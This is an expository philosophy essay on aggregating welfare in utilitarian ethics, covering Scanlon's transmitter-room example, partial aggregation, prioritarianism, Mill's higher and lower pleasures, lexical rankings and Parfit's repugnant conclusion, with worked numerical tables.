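In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons, because they balance gains and losses across a society as a sensible person balances them within a single life. It makes sense for Anna to put up with an hour at the dentist, because she will have healthy teeth next year. But if Boris got the healthy teeth instead, Anna would not be compensated for her hour in the chair. Mackenzie had made much the same complaint when he said that Mill needed to roll all minds into one.

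Taken strictly, the objection is wrong, because a gain to one person can sometimes make up for a loss to another. We may break a stranger's window to rescue a child from a fire, even if no one ever pays for the glass. Utilitarians can also say that they do keep people separate, since they count each person's happiness before adding it up. But a weaker version of the objection remains, which is that gains to some can justify losses to others, but we can't tell when they do from the size of the total alone.

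T. M. Scanlon's best-known example challenges judging acts by total happiness. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes it from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones's arm. His hand is mashed, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury will not get worse if we wait.

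Suppose the wait would take 100,000 units of happiness from Jones and the interruption would take 1 from each viewer. If we simply add up the losses, we should rescue him at once if 50,000 people are watching and leave him there if 200,000 are. Even if his pain were a thousand times worse, a large enough audience would still outweigh it.

Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones however many people are watching. On his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and people can object only on their own behalf. We therefore compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's in turn. No single viewer can complain of anything nearly as bad as an hour of electric shocks, and the viewers may not pool their complaints.

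Writing during the 2006 World Cup, Bertram doubted, presumably as a joke, that this was a good appeal to common convictions. Scanlon has become less confident in his theory, and writes in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) that it and his other main contribution to this way of thinking about morality "may well have been mistakes". Many people who have no theory would still turn off the transmitter.

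### Everyday risks

In the 1990s, the philosopher Alastair Norcross replied to examples like this by pointing out that we already let small benefits outweigh terrible harms. A lower speed limit would save lives, but most of us don't think it wrong to keep a higher one that saves many people a little time.

We can put the transmitter room in the same form. Before the match, ten million viewers each choose between missing fifteen minutes of it and taking a one-in-ten-million chance of an hour in Jones's position. Many would take the chance, since people run similar risks of serious injury when they drive to a friend's house to watch. If they all take it, we should expect about one to end up like Jones. By Harsanyi's third assumption, a risk that everyone prefers to take is also better for society, so his theorem and Norcross's reply rely on the same idea.

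But the drivers share in the benefits of fast roads, and each could accept the risk for their own sake. Jones gets nothing from the match, and by the time we have to decide, he no longer faces just a small risk. We also treat drivers differently once we know who has been unlucky. When someone is trapped in a wreck, the police will close the motorway and delay thousands of people to get that person out. Norcross would say that the people who die because of a higher speed limit are just as real as the one in the wreck, even if we never find out which deaths it caused.

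His argument works against the claim that small benefits can never justify a risk of serious harm, but it is a weaker reason to leave Jones where he is.

### Partial aggregation

Some philosophers add up harms only when the harms are close enough in seriousness. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, begins with two common judgements. We ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but we ought to save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Simply adding up all harms can't justify both judgements, and neither can refusing ever to add them.

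*On Limited Aggregation* sets out Voorhoeve's principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. We add up the relevant claims on each side and ignore the rest. The viewers' claims are far too weak compared with Jones's to be relevant, so we rescue him.

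The difficulty appears when there are harms of intermediate size. Suppose that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim, and that we can help only one of these groups:

| Harm we could prevent | People | Strength of each claim | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Losing a hand | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Breaking a finger | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |

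If the choice is between the life and the hands, we save the hands, because 20 is at least a tenth of 100 and so we choose the larger sum. Between the hands and the fingers, we save the fingers for the same reason, since 4 is at least a tenth of 20. But between the life and the fingers, we save the life, because 4 is less than a tenth of 100, so our three choices form a circle.

If all three groups need help at once, the claims of the people who could lose fingers don't count, and we save the hands. Now suppose someone else rescues the person who was going to die. We should then switch from saving the hands to saving the fingers, even though we weren't going to save that person anyway. In *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, Privitera (2017) argues that Voorhoeve fails to solve two problems that arise because the theory requires cyclic choices. Simply adding up everyone's happiness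 never produces such a cycle. But someone who is sure that we must rescue Jones may find the cycle easier to accept than leaving him there.

### Priority to the worse off

Another response, called prioritarianism, is to keep adding welfare across people but give more weight to gains for those who are badly off. A simple version adds the square roots of people's welfare. A rise from 4 to 16 then counts as much as a rise from 64 to 100, since each adds 2 to the sum.

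Suppose that a government has three tax plans, which would give Anna, Boris and Clara these levels of welfare:

| | Anna | Boris | Clara | Plain sum | Sum of square roots | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low tax | 100 | 36 | 4 | **140** | 18 | 4 |
| Medium tax | 64 | 49 | 16 | 129 | **19** | 16 |
| High tax | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 15 | **25** |

Low tax ranks first by the plain sum, medium tax by the sum of square roots, and high tax by the rule that counts only the worst-off person, usually called maximin. Under high tax, Anna has 39 units less than under medium tax and Boris has 24 less, while Clara has 9 more. Maximin would still rank high tax first if Clara gained only a tenth of a unit. Rawls used a rule of this kind for the basic institutions of a society and applied it to things such as income and opportunities, so he wasn't committed to using it for every choice about welfare.

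Using square roots is an improvement in Clara's case but makes surprisingly little difference in Jones's. Suppose that rescuing him now would raise his welfare from 0 to 100, while each viewer would fall from 100 to 99. It takes 101 viewers to outweigh him under the plain sum and 200 with square roots. A rule that gives more weight to the badly off still adds across people, so a large enough audience always outweighs Jones. Maximin requires us to rescue him, because he is the worst off, but it would also require us to interrupt the match to cure the slight headache of someone who was already the worst-off person in the country.

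When there is risk, giving priority to the worse off can also conflict with what everyone involved wants. Suppose that Anna and Boris can either have 36 each for certain or toss a coin, with 100 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Each cares only about his or her own average score, which is 50 with the toss, so both want to toss. The square roots of their scores add up to 12 without the toss and to 10 with it, whichever way the coin lands. A prioritarian who judges the final outcomes by this sum must therefore refuse them the toss.

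## What did Mill mean by higher pleasures?

All the sums so far have treated pleasure as one kind of thing. An hour at the fair and an hour in a library might give different amounts of it, but a unit was worth the same in either place. Bentham thought this was right, but Mill didn't. Mill's friend Alexander Bain remarked in 1882 that Mill's two or three pages on the subject had received more attention from critics than the rest of the book put together (quoted in Vergara, 2011, *Bentham and Mill on the "Quality" of Pleasures*).

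### Push-pin and poetry

Bentham's best-known remark on the subject comes from *The Rationale of Reward* (1825), in a chapter on what governments should do for the arts and sciences. He held that the arts of amusement are valuable exactly in proportion to the pleasure they yield. Prejudice apart, he wrote, push-pin (a children's game played with pins) "is of equal value with the arts and sciences of music and poetry", and if it gives more pleasure it is worth more than either. He argued that everybody can play push-pin, while only a few people relish poetry, and that the game is always innocent, while poets make their living by stirring up passions and prejudices. He thought the Russian minister Potemkin was better occupied playing solitaire than reading the *Iliad*.

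Bentham objected to critics like Joseph Addison, who had ridiculed acrostics and puppet shows. He thought Addison took pleasures away from the readers who obeyed him and exposed the rest to their friends' contempt. Bentham would call a taste good only if it was for pleasures that also bring some later benefit. He concluded that rich nations need not spend public money on the arts of amusement, because people who enjoy them will pay for them.

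Most people know Bentham's remark in Mill's version, "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry". The Classical Utilitarianism Web Site's *The Rationale of Reward* calls this a charitable misquotation. The English text is itself a translation back from a French edition, so we can't be sure of Bentham's exact words either. With Mill's condition, the remark follows from quantitative hedonism, the view that only the amount of pleasure matters. Bentham made the bolder suggestion that push-pin might well be better than poetry.

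### "A doctrine worthy only of swine"

Remarks like this made it easy to call utilitarianism a philosophy fit for pigs. Ancient critics had said the same of Epicureanism, and Thomas Carlyle had recently mocked "pig philosophy". Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* that such critics assume people can enjoy only what pigs enjoy.

Earlier utilitarians also ranked mental pleasures above bodily ones because mental pleasures last longer, cost less and do less harm. Mill thought they had fully proved their case, but he also held that some pleasures are better in themselves. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility* (2010), illustrates the difference with a prisoner who faces execution in the morning. The prisoner can spend the evening on poetry or on push-pin, and would get the same amount of pleasure from each. Since he won't live to enjoy the lasting benefits of poetry, Bentham would have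 to rate the two equally, but Mill would still recommend poetry.

### The test

Mill's test for which of two pleasures is better in quality is to ask people who have experienced both. These judges must be equally able to enjoy both and must set aside any feeling that they morally ought to prefer one. They should also be in the habit of observing themselves. If they disagree, the majority decides, and the verdict is final. Mill adds that we have no better way of telling which of two pleasures is more intense, or whether a pleasure is worth a certain pain.

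Saunders compares the judges to a jury, whose verdict is final even though the jurors may be wrong about what happened. On this view, the judges' preference is evidence that one pleasure is better but doesn't make it better. That seems the natural reading, but it leaves open what the judges have noticed about the better pleasure, and Hauskeller (2011) complains in *No Philosophy for Swine* that Mill never tells us. If we ask what makes a car good and hear only that experienced drivers prefer it, we learn which car to buy but not what makes it good. The closest Mill comes to an answer is a "sense of dignity", which he thinks everyone has in some form and which makes us unwilling to sink into a lower kind of existence.

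Mill sets two conditions for saying that one pleasure is so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters. The judges must prefer it even though they know it brings more discontent, and they must refuse to give it up for any quantity of the other pleasure "which their nature is capable of".

Meeting the first condition does little to show that a pleasure is higher in quality. Suppose an evening spent writing a poem brings 20 units of pleasure and 8 of discontent, while an evening of cards brings 10 units of pleasure and no discontent. Someone who cares only about amounts will choose the poem despite the discontent, because it leaves a net 12 units of pleasure and cards leave 10.

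The second condition is much harder to meet, but meeting it still doesn't show that the preferred pleasure is better in quality, because there is a limit to how much of any pleasure one person can have. If a lifetime of cards could never bring someone more than 5,000 units of pleasure, and she expects 6,000 from a lifetime of poetry, she will refuse to give up poetry for any amount of cards simply because she expects more pleasure from it. To rule this out, we would have to offer her a lifetime of cards in exchange for a small amount of poetry, but Mill doesn't say how much of the better pleasure the judges are refusing to give up.

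### Three readings

Jonathan Riley reads Mill as giving higher pleasures strict priority. In passages that Hauskeller quotes, Riley holds that a higher pleasure is infinitely superior to a lower one, so a few units of it outweigh any finite number of units of the lower one. The best evidence for this reading is an 1854 diary entry in which Mill wrote that "less of a higher kind is preferable to more of a lower" and set no limit on how much more. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical, after the order of words in a dictionary. Saunders compares it to a football league in which goal difference only separates teams that are level on points. A poetry lover who followed this ranking would eat dessert only when it didn't reduce the poetry she enjoyed. If philosophy ranks above poetry, she should also give up poetry whenever it reduces the philosophy she enjoys.

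Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, points out that Riley has to read "which their nature is capable of" as if it meant "any finite amount". No one can eat even a million desserts. The published passage therefore supports only the claim that a higher pleasure beats a lifetime's supply of a lower one. The difference between a lifetime's supply and any finite amount hardly affects a single person's choices, but it matters once we add up the pleasures of many people.

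Saunders thinks that more quantity can usually make up for lower quality, and higher quality for less quantity. Mill writes that the judges' preference also gives us the rule for measuring quality against quantity, and we would hardly need such a rule if higher quality always outweighed quantity. The passage about judges who would not give up one pleasure for any quantity of another begins with "if", so Mill may be describing an extreme case. Saunders also doesn't find two separate classes of pleasure in Mill, as chess may be higher than draughts, and draughts higher than push-pin.

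*Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism* (Saunders, 2016) describes quality as value per unit of quantity. Suppose that the first hour of reading poetry gives 4 units of pleasure worth 3 points each, and an hour of eating chocolate cake gives 10 units worth 1 point each. The poetry is worth 12 points and the cake 10. By the third hour the reader is getting tired and the poetry gives only 2 units, so it is worth 6 points, less than the cake's 10.

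Saunders allows that some differences in quality may be too large for any quantity to make up for. The philosopher Edmund Gettier published one celebrated paper and little else of note. A hiring committee might reasonably prefer someone with a long list of papers only slightly worse than his best. But it could also reasonably prefer Gettier to someone with any number of papers at the level of an average student.

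Beaumont proposes that Mill was ranking whole ways of living. Most of Mill's famous examples do compare lives. He says it is "better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied", and better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a satisfied fool. This helps with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who describes three lives:

| | Pleasure in books | Pleasure in dessert |
|---|---|---|
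| Life 1 | Abundant | None |
| Life 2 | None | Abundant |
| Life 3 | Slightly less than in Life 1 | Abundant |

Most people would choose Life 3, although it means giving up some reading for dessert. If books had strict priority, Life 1 would be better. On Beaumont's interpretation, Lives 1 and 3 belong to the same way of living, that of someone who can enjoy books, and the choice between them may depend only on amounts. Mill's ranking applies when we compare either of them with the life of someone who has no capacity for reading.

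This reading fits the pig and the fool very well, and it explains why Mill worries more about people who lose the ability to enjoy higher pleasures than about people who sometimes choose lower ones. But it requires that we take a special pleasure in our way of living as a whole, and Mill never clearly says in *Utilitarianism* that this is what he is ranking. He also says that the pleasures of the intellect are worth more than those of mere sensation, which sounds like a ranking of pleasures themselves. Saunders suspects that Mill mistakenly slid from one comparison to the other.

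Of the three readings, the strict one fits the published text worst. The other two can lead to different decisions. If a town has to choose between a library and a swimming pool, and everyone will still be able to read and swim either way, Mill has no reason on Beaumont's reading to give the library extra weight, but he may have one on Saunders's.

### Is it still hedonism?

Bradley thought Mill had made it impossible to add up pleasures. If we may prefer a small amount of a higher pleasure to a large amount of a lower one, he argued, we can't decide between them until we measure both in the same unit, so "you must go to quantity or nothing". G. E. Moore objected in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that anyone who takes quality into account implies that something besides pleasure is good as an end. E. F. Carritt later compared Mill to a man who says he cares for nothing but money, provided he comes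 by it honestly.

Bradley's objection is the easier one to answer. In the example of the poetry and the cake, both pleasures can be measured in value, with quality as a multiplier. Unlike Hutcheson, Mill gives extra weight to certain pleasures rather than to certain people, so he can still say that the same pleasure counts equally whoever feels it. He leaves the multiplier to the judges, but they would have to agree on the numbers, and Mill gives no reason to think they would. Bradley has a better case against the strict reading, because no ordinary number is large enough to be the multiplier.

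Saunders replies to Moore that someone who cares only about wine may still prefer a glass of good wine to a bottle of bad wine. In the same way, a hedonist who cares only about pleasure may still prefer the better pleasure.

The example shows that someone can care about one thing without caring only about how much of it there is. But hedonists have usually claimed both that only pleasures make a person's life better and that pleasures do so only because they are pleasant. Roger Crisp calls this combination "full" hedonism. Mill can keep the first claim, but he gives up the second if he holds that an hour of poetry is worth more than an equally pleasant hour of push-pin because it is nobler. Saunders accepts something like this and thinks that whether we still call the theory hedonism is little more than semantics.

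Two doctors might do the same admirable work, one without pleasure and the other with slight enjoyment. On this theory, the nobility of the work adds nothing to how well the first doctor's life goes, but it multiplies the value of the second doctor's enjoyment. It is hard to see why nobility would be worth so much when someone enjoys it but nothing when nobody does. Moore's objection survives in this form, but *The quest for a qualitative hedonism* (Dorsey, 2024) argues that a version based on the value theory of the British Moralists can avoid the classic challenges, so the question is still open.

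Vergara defends Mill by pointing to his use of the word "quality" in *System of Logic* (1843). Mill says there that a gallon of water and a gallon of wine differ in quality, and he doesn't mean that wine is better. This is a useful warning against assuming that a difference in quality means a difference in value, but it can't fully explain Mill's view of pleasures, because in *Utilitarianism* he writes of a "superiority in quality" and explicitly says that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others.

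Mill could have kept both hedonist claims by saying that higher pleasures are simply more pleasant. Crisp and Kringelbach (2017), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, read him this way. They take "quantity" to mean the intensity of a sensation, so listening to an opera can be less intense than drinking lemonade on a hot day but more pleasant. They also ask whether pleasantness itself could come in a higher and a lower kind, which we might expect to find in different parts of the brain. But the imaging studies they review suggest that food, sex, drugs, music, art and the company of friends activate overlapping networks, as if the brain used a common currency.

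This is some evidence against two kinds of pleasantness. But two experiences can activate the same brain regions and still differ in ways that a scanner doesn't detect, and Crisp and Kringelbach allow that thinking might transform the experience as a whole. Their evidence also has no bearing on whether nobility makes a pleasure more valuable, because brain scans don't measure nobility.

### What experienced people choose

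Mill called it an "unquestionable fact" that people who know both kinds of pleasure prefer a way of life that uses their higher faculties. In *Books before Chocolate?*, Schaupp (2013) argues that Mill's evidence is inconclusive. People who would not give up reading for any amount of chocolate may just want some of each, and might be equally unwilling to give up chocolate for books. Hauskeller imagines a fairy godmother who offers him endless sexual pleasure if he never reads again, and later every book ever written if he gives up all bodily pleasures. He would refuse both offers. On an ordinary evening, he says, his choice between sex and the opera would depend on things like how long he had gone without each.

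Saunders replies that Mill's question, properly understood, is whether we would rather have some of one pleasure or some of the other, so it shouldn't involve giving up variety. People who are tired of poetry can choose push-pin for the evening without changing their minds about which is better. Saunders also notes that Mill did not say every bodily pleasure is a lower one. Sex in a long and loving relationship may involve faculties that a one-night stand does not. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill on The Good Life* (2020) makes the same point about football, which someone who knows the game well can enjoy intellectually and aesthetically. It adds that Mill, who hardly played as a child, may not have been a competent judge of some bodily pleasures.

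These replies are reasonable, but they make the doctrine less definite. If both sex and football can be higher pleasures when people enjoy them in the right way, we can no longer tell from a list of activities which pleasures are higher.

Saunders also denies that Mill was trying to prove that people prefer higher pleasures. On this reading, critics like Carlyle already believed that poetry was better than push-pin, so Mill only had to show that a utilitarian could agree with them. That argument answers Carlyle, but it gives Bentham no reason to change his mind, and it wouldn't help a town council decide whether to subsidise poetry.

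Mill knew that many educated people choose lower pleasures. He thought some give in to temptation, as people do when they ruin their health while knowing that health is the greater good, and others have lost the ability to enjoy higher ones. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which soon dies if people's work and company give them no chance to use it. Hauskeller objects that this makes the test circular, since we identify higher pleasures by asking competent judges, and we identify competent judges by their preference for higher pleasures.

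Mill's test need not be circular, because he officially requires only that the judges can enjoy both pleasures, and we can check that without knowing which they prefer. For example, we could ask a retired teacher who has given up Greek plays for quiz shows to spend a week reading the plays again. If they bore her, Mill may set her opinion aside. If she enjoys them as much as ever and still goes back to the quiz shows, she is a competent judge and her preference counts against his ranking. Mill doubted, without having checked, that anyone like her had ever calmly made that choice.

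Even a clear preference would be hard to interpret. Saunders points out that when someone chooses a small glass of wine over a large one, we can see that the amount was smaller and infer that she thought the wine was better. With pleasures, we can observe only how long they last, not how intense they are. A judge who prefers one hour of poetry to two hours of push-pin may think poetry is better in kind, or may find it three times as intense.

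No experiment seems to have put Mill's question directly to people who know both pleasures well, but there is related research. *Beauty, the feeling* (Brielmann, Nuzzo and Pelli, 2021) covers ten experiments in which 851 people in the United States, Britain and India reported what they felt while looking at an image, listening to music or recalling an experience of beauty. The experiences they rated most beautiful typically involved intense pleasure and a sense of meaning. But the beautiful experiences they remembered were usually active and social, like a family holiday, and rarely involved art. Nobody had to rank one pleasure against another, so the results don't refute Mill, but they do suggest that poetry and opera are poor examples of what most people value highly.

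Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *The folk concept of the good life*, gave people short stories about characters who took part in socially approved wrongdoing against outsiders. For a large majority, a character's badness greatly lowered their judgement of whether he had a good life but did not affect their judgement of whether he was happy. This is awkward for Mill, who thought that a person of conscience would refuse to become a contented rascal, and that anyone who sees this refusal as a sacrifice of happiness has confused happiness with contentment. The participants seem to have thought that the rascal could be perfectly happy and still not have a good life.

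### Who trained the judges?

Mill blamed the loss of higher tastes on circumstances. He thought many people take to inferior pleasures because they have no time or opportunity for others (their preferences are adaptive), so he was unwilling to treat their choices as a considered verdict. He saw no reason why everyone born in a civilised country shouldn't have enough education to take an intelligent interest in art, history and nature, so he didn't think only the rich could become competent judges.

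But an expensive school can create a taste for poetry, just as long hours in a factory can destroy one, and it can also teach contempt for push-pin. Mill asks his judges to ignore any moral obligation to prefer the higher pleasure, but not the wish to seem refined, and he even mentions pride as one possible explanation of their preference. Bentham would have compared these judges to Addison's readers.

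A better panel would include people who came to both pleasures without learning to look down on either, such as a miner who plays the cornet in a brass band and darts in the pub. It would exclude an opera-goer who has tried darts once. It is also hard to see how Socrates could qualify to judge between his own life and the fool's. Mill says that Socrates "knows both sides", but he has presumably never been a contented fool. At most he has enjoyed some of the fool's pleasures, and he experienced them with his own mind rather than the fool's.

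## What happens to the total if some pleasures outrank any quantity of others?

On the strictest reading of Mill, a little of a higher pleasure is worth more than any amount of a lower one. One person choosing how to spend an evening could follow this ranking easily enough. But the greatest happiness principle also requires adding up happiness across people, which is hard to combine with the ranking.

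### Haydn and the oyster

In *Mill on Utilitarianism*, Crisp (1997) imagines a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers it either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be cheerful, popular and successful, or the life of an oyster, which will feel only a mild pleasure like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. The soul asks for Haydn. The angel wants to get rid of the oyster life, so it improves the offer. Haydn will still die at 77, but the oyster can live as long as the soul likes.

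If we add up pleasure as Bentham did, the soul should choose the oyster's life once that life is long enough. Suppose Haydn gets 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster gets 1. Haydn's total over his 77 years is 77,000, so an oyster that lives for 77,001 years does better. If Haydn's pleasures are worth a thousand times as much, the oyster needs a little over 77 million years. Multiplying Haydn's pleasures by some number for their quality only increases how long the oyster must live. Boredom wouldn't reduce the oyster's total, because in Crisp's story its enjoyment never fades.

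Some philosophers have accepted this. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, cites J. M. E. McTaggart, who in 1927 judged that an oyster-like life, if long enough, would be better than a million years of knowledge, virtue and love. McTaggart expected other people to find this conclusion repugnant.

Crisp thinks many people will say that the length of the oyster's life doesn't matter, and he thinks Mill can agree with them. On this view, one of Haydn's pleasures, such as conducting his Oxford Symphony at his own degree ceremony, could be worth more than any amount of the oyster's pleasure.

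### Two numbers instead of one

To state such a ranking exactly, we can write each life as a pair (H, L), where H is the amount of higher pleasure in it and L is the amount of lower pleasure. Higher pleasure has lexical priority if (H₁, L₁) is better than (H₂, L₂) whenever

- H₁ > H₂, or
- H₁ = H₂ and L₁ > L₂,

and in no other case. So (3, 0) beats (2, 1,000,000), and lower pleasure matters only between lives with exactly the same H.

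This is a problem for anyone who needs a single score to maximise. If H and L can both vary continuously, we can't give each life one real number that puts all the lives in the right order. If we could, the life (2.5, 1) would score higher than (2.5, 0), because it is better, and there would be a fraction (one whole number divided by another) between the two scores. The same would be true for every other value of H. These gaps between scores couldn't overlap, because every life with H = 2.5 would score less than every life with a larger H, so each value of H would need a different fraction. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that a continuous line has more points than there are fractions, so no such scoring is possible.

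Giving H a very large weight, for example by maximising 1,000,000H + L, does not preserve its priority, because 1,000,001 units of L outweigh one unit of H. A two-stage rule, which finds the options with the most H and then chooses whichever of them has the most L, follows the ranking exactly. But if H is continuous, two options will rarely tie on H, so L will rarely affect the choice. If a town council estimates that one plan will produce 40.0001 units of higher pleasure and another 40, it must choose the first plan however much more L the second would produce, even though the difference in H could easily come from a survey error.

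The difficulty disappears if higher pleasure comes in whole steps, because we can then fit every value of L between one step and the next. More generally, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) note in *Value Superiority* that real numbers can represent any complete and consistent ranking whose levels can be counted one by one.

### One life and many

Let a person's welfare be

u = h + L/(L + 1)

where h, the amount of higher pleasure, is a whole number. The fraction L/(L + 1) grows with L but never reaches 1. It is 0.5 when L is 1, 0.9 when L is 9 and 0.999 when L is 999. No amount of lower pleasure in one life is worth a unit of h, so the soul should choose Haydn however long the oyster lives. We also have one number for each person, and we can add these numbers up.

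| | h for each person | L for each person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at a concert | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One person with a vast amount of lower pleasure | 0 | 1,000,000,000 | just under 1 |
| Three people with a little lower pleasure | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The three people outweigh the concert-goer, although a billion units of lower pleasure in a single life would not. A given amount of lower pleasure adds more to the total when it is spread across more people. If each person gets only 0.001 of a unit, 1,002 people outweigh the concert-goer, even though they have just 1.002 units of lower pleasure between them.

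The particular formula doesn't matter. If a small amount of lower pleasure adds anything to one person's number, enough people with that amount will add up to more than 1, so a hierarchy that holds within each life no longer holds when we add across lives.

To keep the hierarchy, we have to apply it to the totals. We add up everyone's higher and lower pleasures separately, and compare the lower totals only if the higher totals are equal. The concert-goer now wins, since (1, 0) beats (0, 3), but (1, 0) also beats (0, 10,000,000). Suppose a government can either relieve ten million people of toothache for a night or give one more person an evening of Haydn. If relief from toothache counts as lower pleasure, then under this ranking the government should provide the concert.

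Millgram, in *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes*, complains that philosophers argue about mathematical models of higher pleasures when Mill was interested in the psychology of those pleasures. He thinks that any model which yields the right preferences is as good as any other. This is fair if we only want to describe one person's choices, because the formula and the lexical ranking rank one person's possible lives identically when h is a whole number. But when other people are involved, the two models give different answers about whether to help one concert-goer or three people with simpler tastes.

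A defender of the ranking can reply, as Crisp does, that people often need physical comfort before they can pursue higher pleasures. Some of the ten million might read a book once their toothache stopped. But then the relief matters mainly because it lets them read. Relief for people who wouldn't go on to read, or for animals with no higher pleasures, would count only as a tie-breaker, although Mill wanted the principle to cover every creature that can feel.

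We could instead count severe suffering as a negative amount in the first total. Jones's suffering in the transmitter room would then outweigh the pleasure of any number of football viewers, if watching football is a lower pleasure. But we would have to decide how bad a pain must be to count in the first total, and the mildest pain that counted would outweigh any number of slightly milder ones.

### Small chances

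The ranking has even more extreme results when outcomes are uncertain. If we multiply each amount by its probability, as we did for the fair, a one-in-a-billion chance of a unit of higher pleasure counts as 0.000000001 of H. That is more than zero, so it outranks guaranteed relief for ten million people. Almost anything a government does will slightly change somebody's chance of a higher pleasure, so lower pleasures would practically never affect its decisions.

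Nebel points out that lexical priority at least works better than treating higher pleasures as infinitely valuable. One per cent of infinity is still infinite, so a 1% chance of a concert would be as good as a 99% chance. A lexical ranking favours the higher chance. But he thinks it is hard to avoid absurd results in choices involving risk if any amount of one good is better than any amount of another.

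A natural response is to ignore very small probabilities, such as anything below one in a million. Suppose a policy exposes each of a billion people to a one-in-two-million risk of losing a unit of higher pleasure. If we look at each person separately, we ignore the risk, although we should expect about 500 people to lose a unit. If we look at everyone together, somebody will almost certainly lose one, and preventing this takes priority over any amount of lower pleasure.

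With the formula h + L/(L + 1), a one-in-a-billion chance of a unit of h is worth only a billionth of a point, so tiny chances don't dominate. But even within one life, lower pleasures can then outweigh a chance of a higher one. Nine certain units of lower pleasure are worth 0.9, more than the 0.8 for an 80% chance of one unit of h. Someone who would never give up a concert for any quantity of cake should therefore give up an 80% chance of a concert for 9 units of cake.

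### A series of small steps

Crisp raises another puzzle in a note. If we order pleasures from the most bodily to the most intellectual, the break must come somewhere, and it is hard to see why a small change at that point should make such an enormous difference. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, gives a musical example. Mozart and muzak (bland background music) seem to belong to different categories, but Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other music is not far below Haydn's, and so on down to muzak.

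Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call one good *strongly superior* to another if a single unit of it is better than any number of units of the other. It is *weakly superior* if some number of units, perhaps a large one, is better than any number of units of the other. They prove that if the first good in a finite sequence is weakly superior to the last, then some good in the sequence is weakly superior to the next one.

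To prove this, suppose that 100 hours of Mozart are better than any amount of muzak, and compare them with Haydn. If no amount of Haydn is as good as 100 hours of Mozart, we have found the break. Otherwise some amount of Haydn, say 120 hours, is as good. Then 120 hours of Haydn must also be better than any amount of muzak, and we can compare them with the next composer. The list is finite, so if we don't find a break earlier, we will find one when we reach muzak.

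But the break need not be strong. In Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's example, the first units of goods A, B and C are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further unit of the same good is worth half as much as the one before.

| | One unit | Two units | Three units | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One unit of A is better than any number of units of C, because 5 is more than 4. But three units of B are better than one of A, and three of C are better than one of B, so neither step is a strong break. Both are weak breaks, because two units of A are better than any number of B, and two of B are better than any number of C.

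Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think we can either give up on superiority or accept that weak superiority can hold between goods of nearly equal value. They suggest the second option is hard to believe for pleasures that differ slightly in intensity, but easier to believe if things other than pleasure also make a life go well, which hedonists deny.

The example also depends on each further unit being worth less. Suppose instead that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse, whatever else the whole contains. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that there must then be a strong break somewhere. If the units were minutes, one minute of some composer's music would be better than any number of hours of the next best composer's.

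### The repugnant conclusion

A problem about population led Parfit to think about Mozart and muzak. Suppose ten billion people have excellent lives worth 100 units each, for a total of a trillion units. A population of more than ten trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.1 units each, would have a larger total. Anyone who maximises the total must therefore prefer the second population, other things being equal. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. In his version, nothing bad ever happens to the people in the larger population, but all they have is muzak and potatoes.

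Maximising the average avoids this result but has other odd implications. Parfit remarks that, on this view, it could be best if only people in the best-off nation, such as Norwegians, had any more children.

Parfit first considered a single life. He imagined choosing between another hundred years of extremely high quality, which he called the Century of Ecstasy, and an endless life of muzak and potatoes, which he called the Drab Eternity. He preferred the century, and compared his view to Mill's claim that human pleasures differ in quality from a pig's. He then suggested that, for populations too, a change that greatly benefits people overall can still be for the worse if it destroys one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. He knew that this view was hard to defend because a smooth series runs from Mozart to muzak, and he wrote that it sometimes seemed to him "crazy".

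A Millian ranking within each life does not by itself avoid the repugnant conclusion. With the formula h + L/(L + 1), the Century of Ecstasy is worth more than the Drab Eternity, because the value of a life of muzak and potatoes never reaches 1. But suppose each excellent life has h = 100 and each drab one has L = 1. Ten billion excellent lives are then worth a trillion in total. Each drab life is worth 1/2, so more than two trillion of them are worth more than the excellent lives.

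Nebel avoids the conclusion by dividing what makes life worth living into important and trivial goods, and ranking the total of important goods above the total of trivial ones. He supposes that lives barely worth living contain only trivial goods, so however many such lives there are, their total of important goods is zero. The drawback is that a single excellent life would be better than any number of drab ones. Beaumont describes an even less attractive possibility, which he calls the Extreme Conclusion, where one person with a life marginally better than a good one could outweigh any number of people with good lives.

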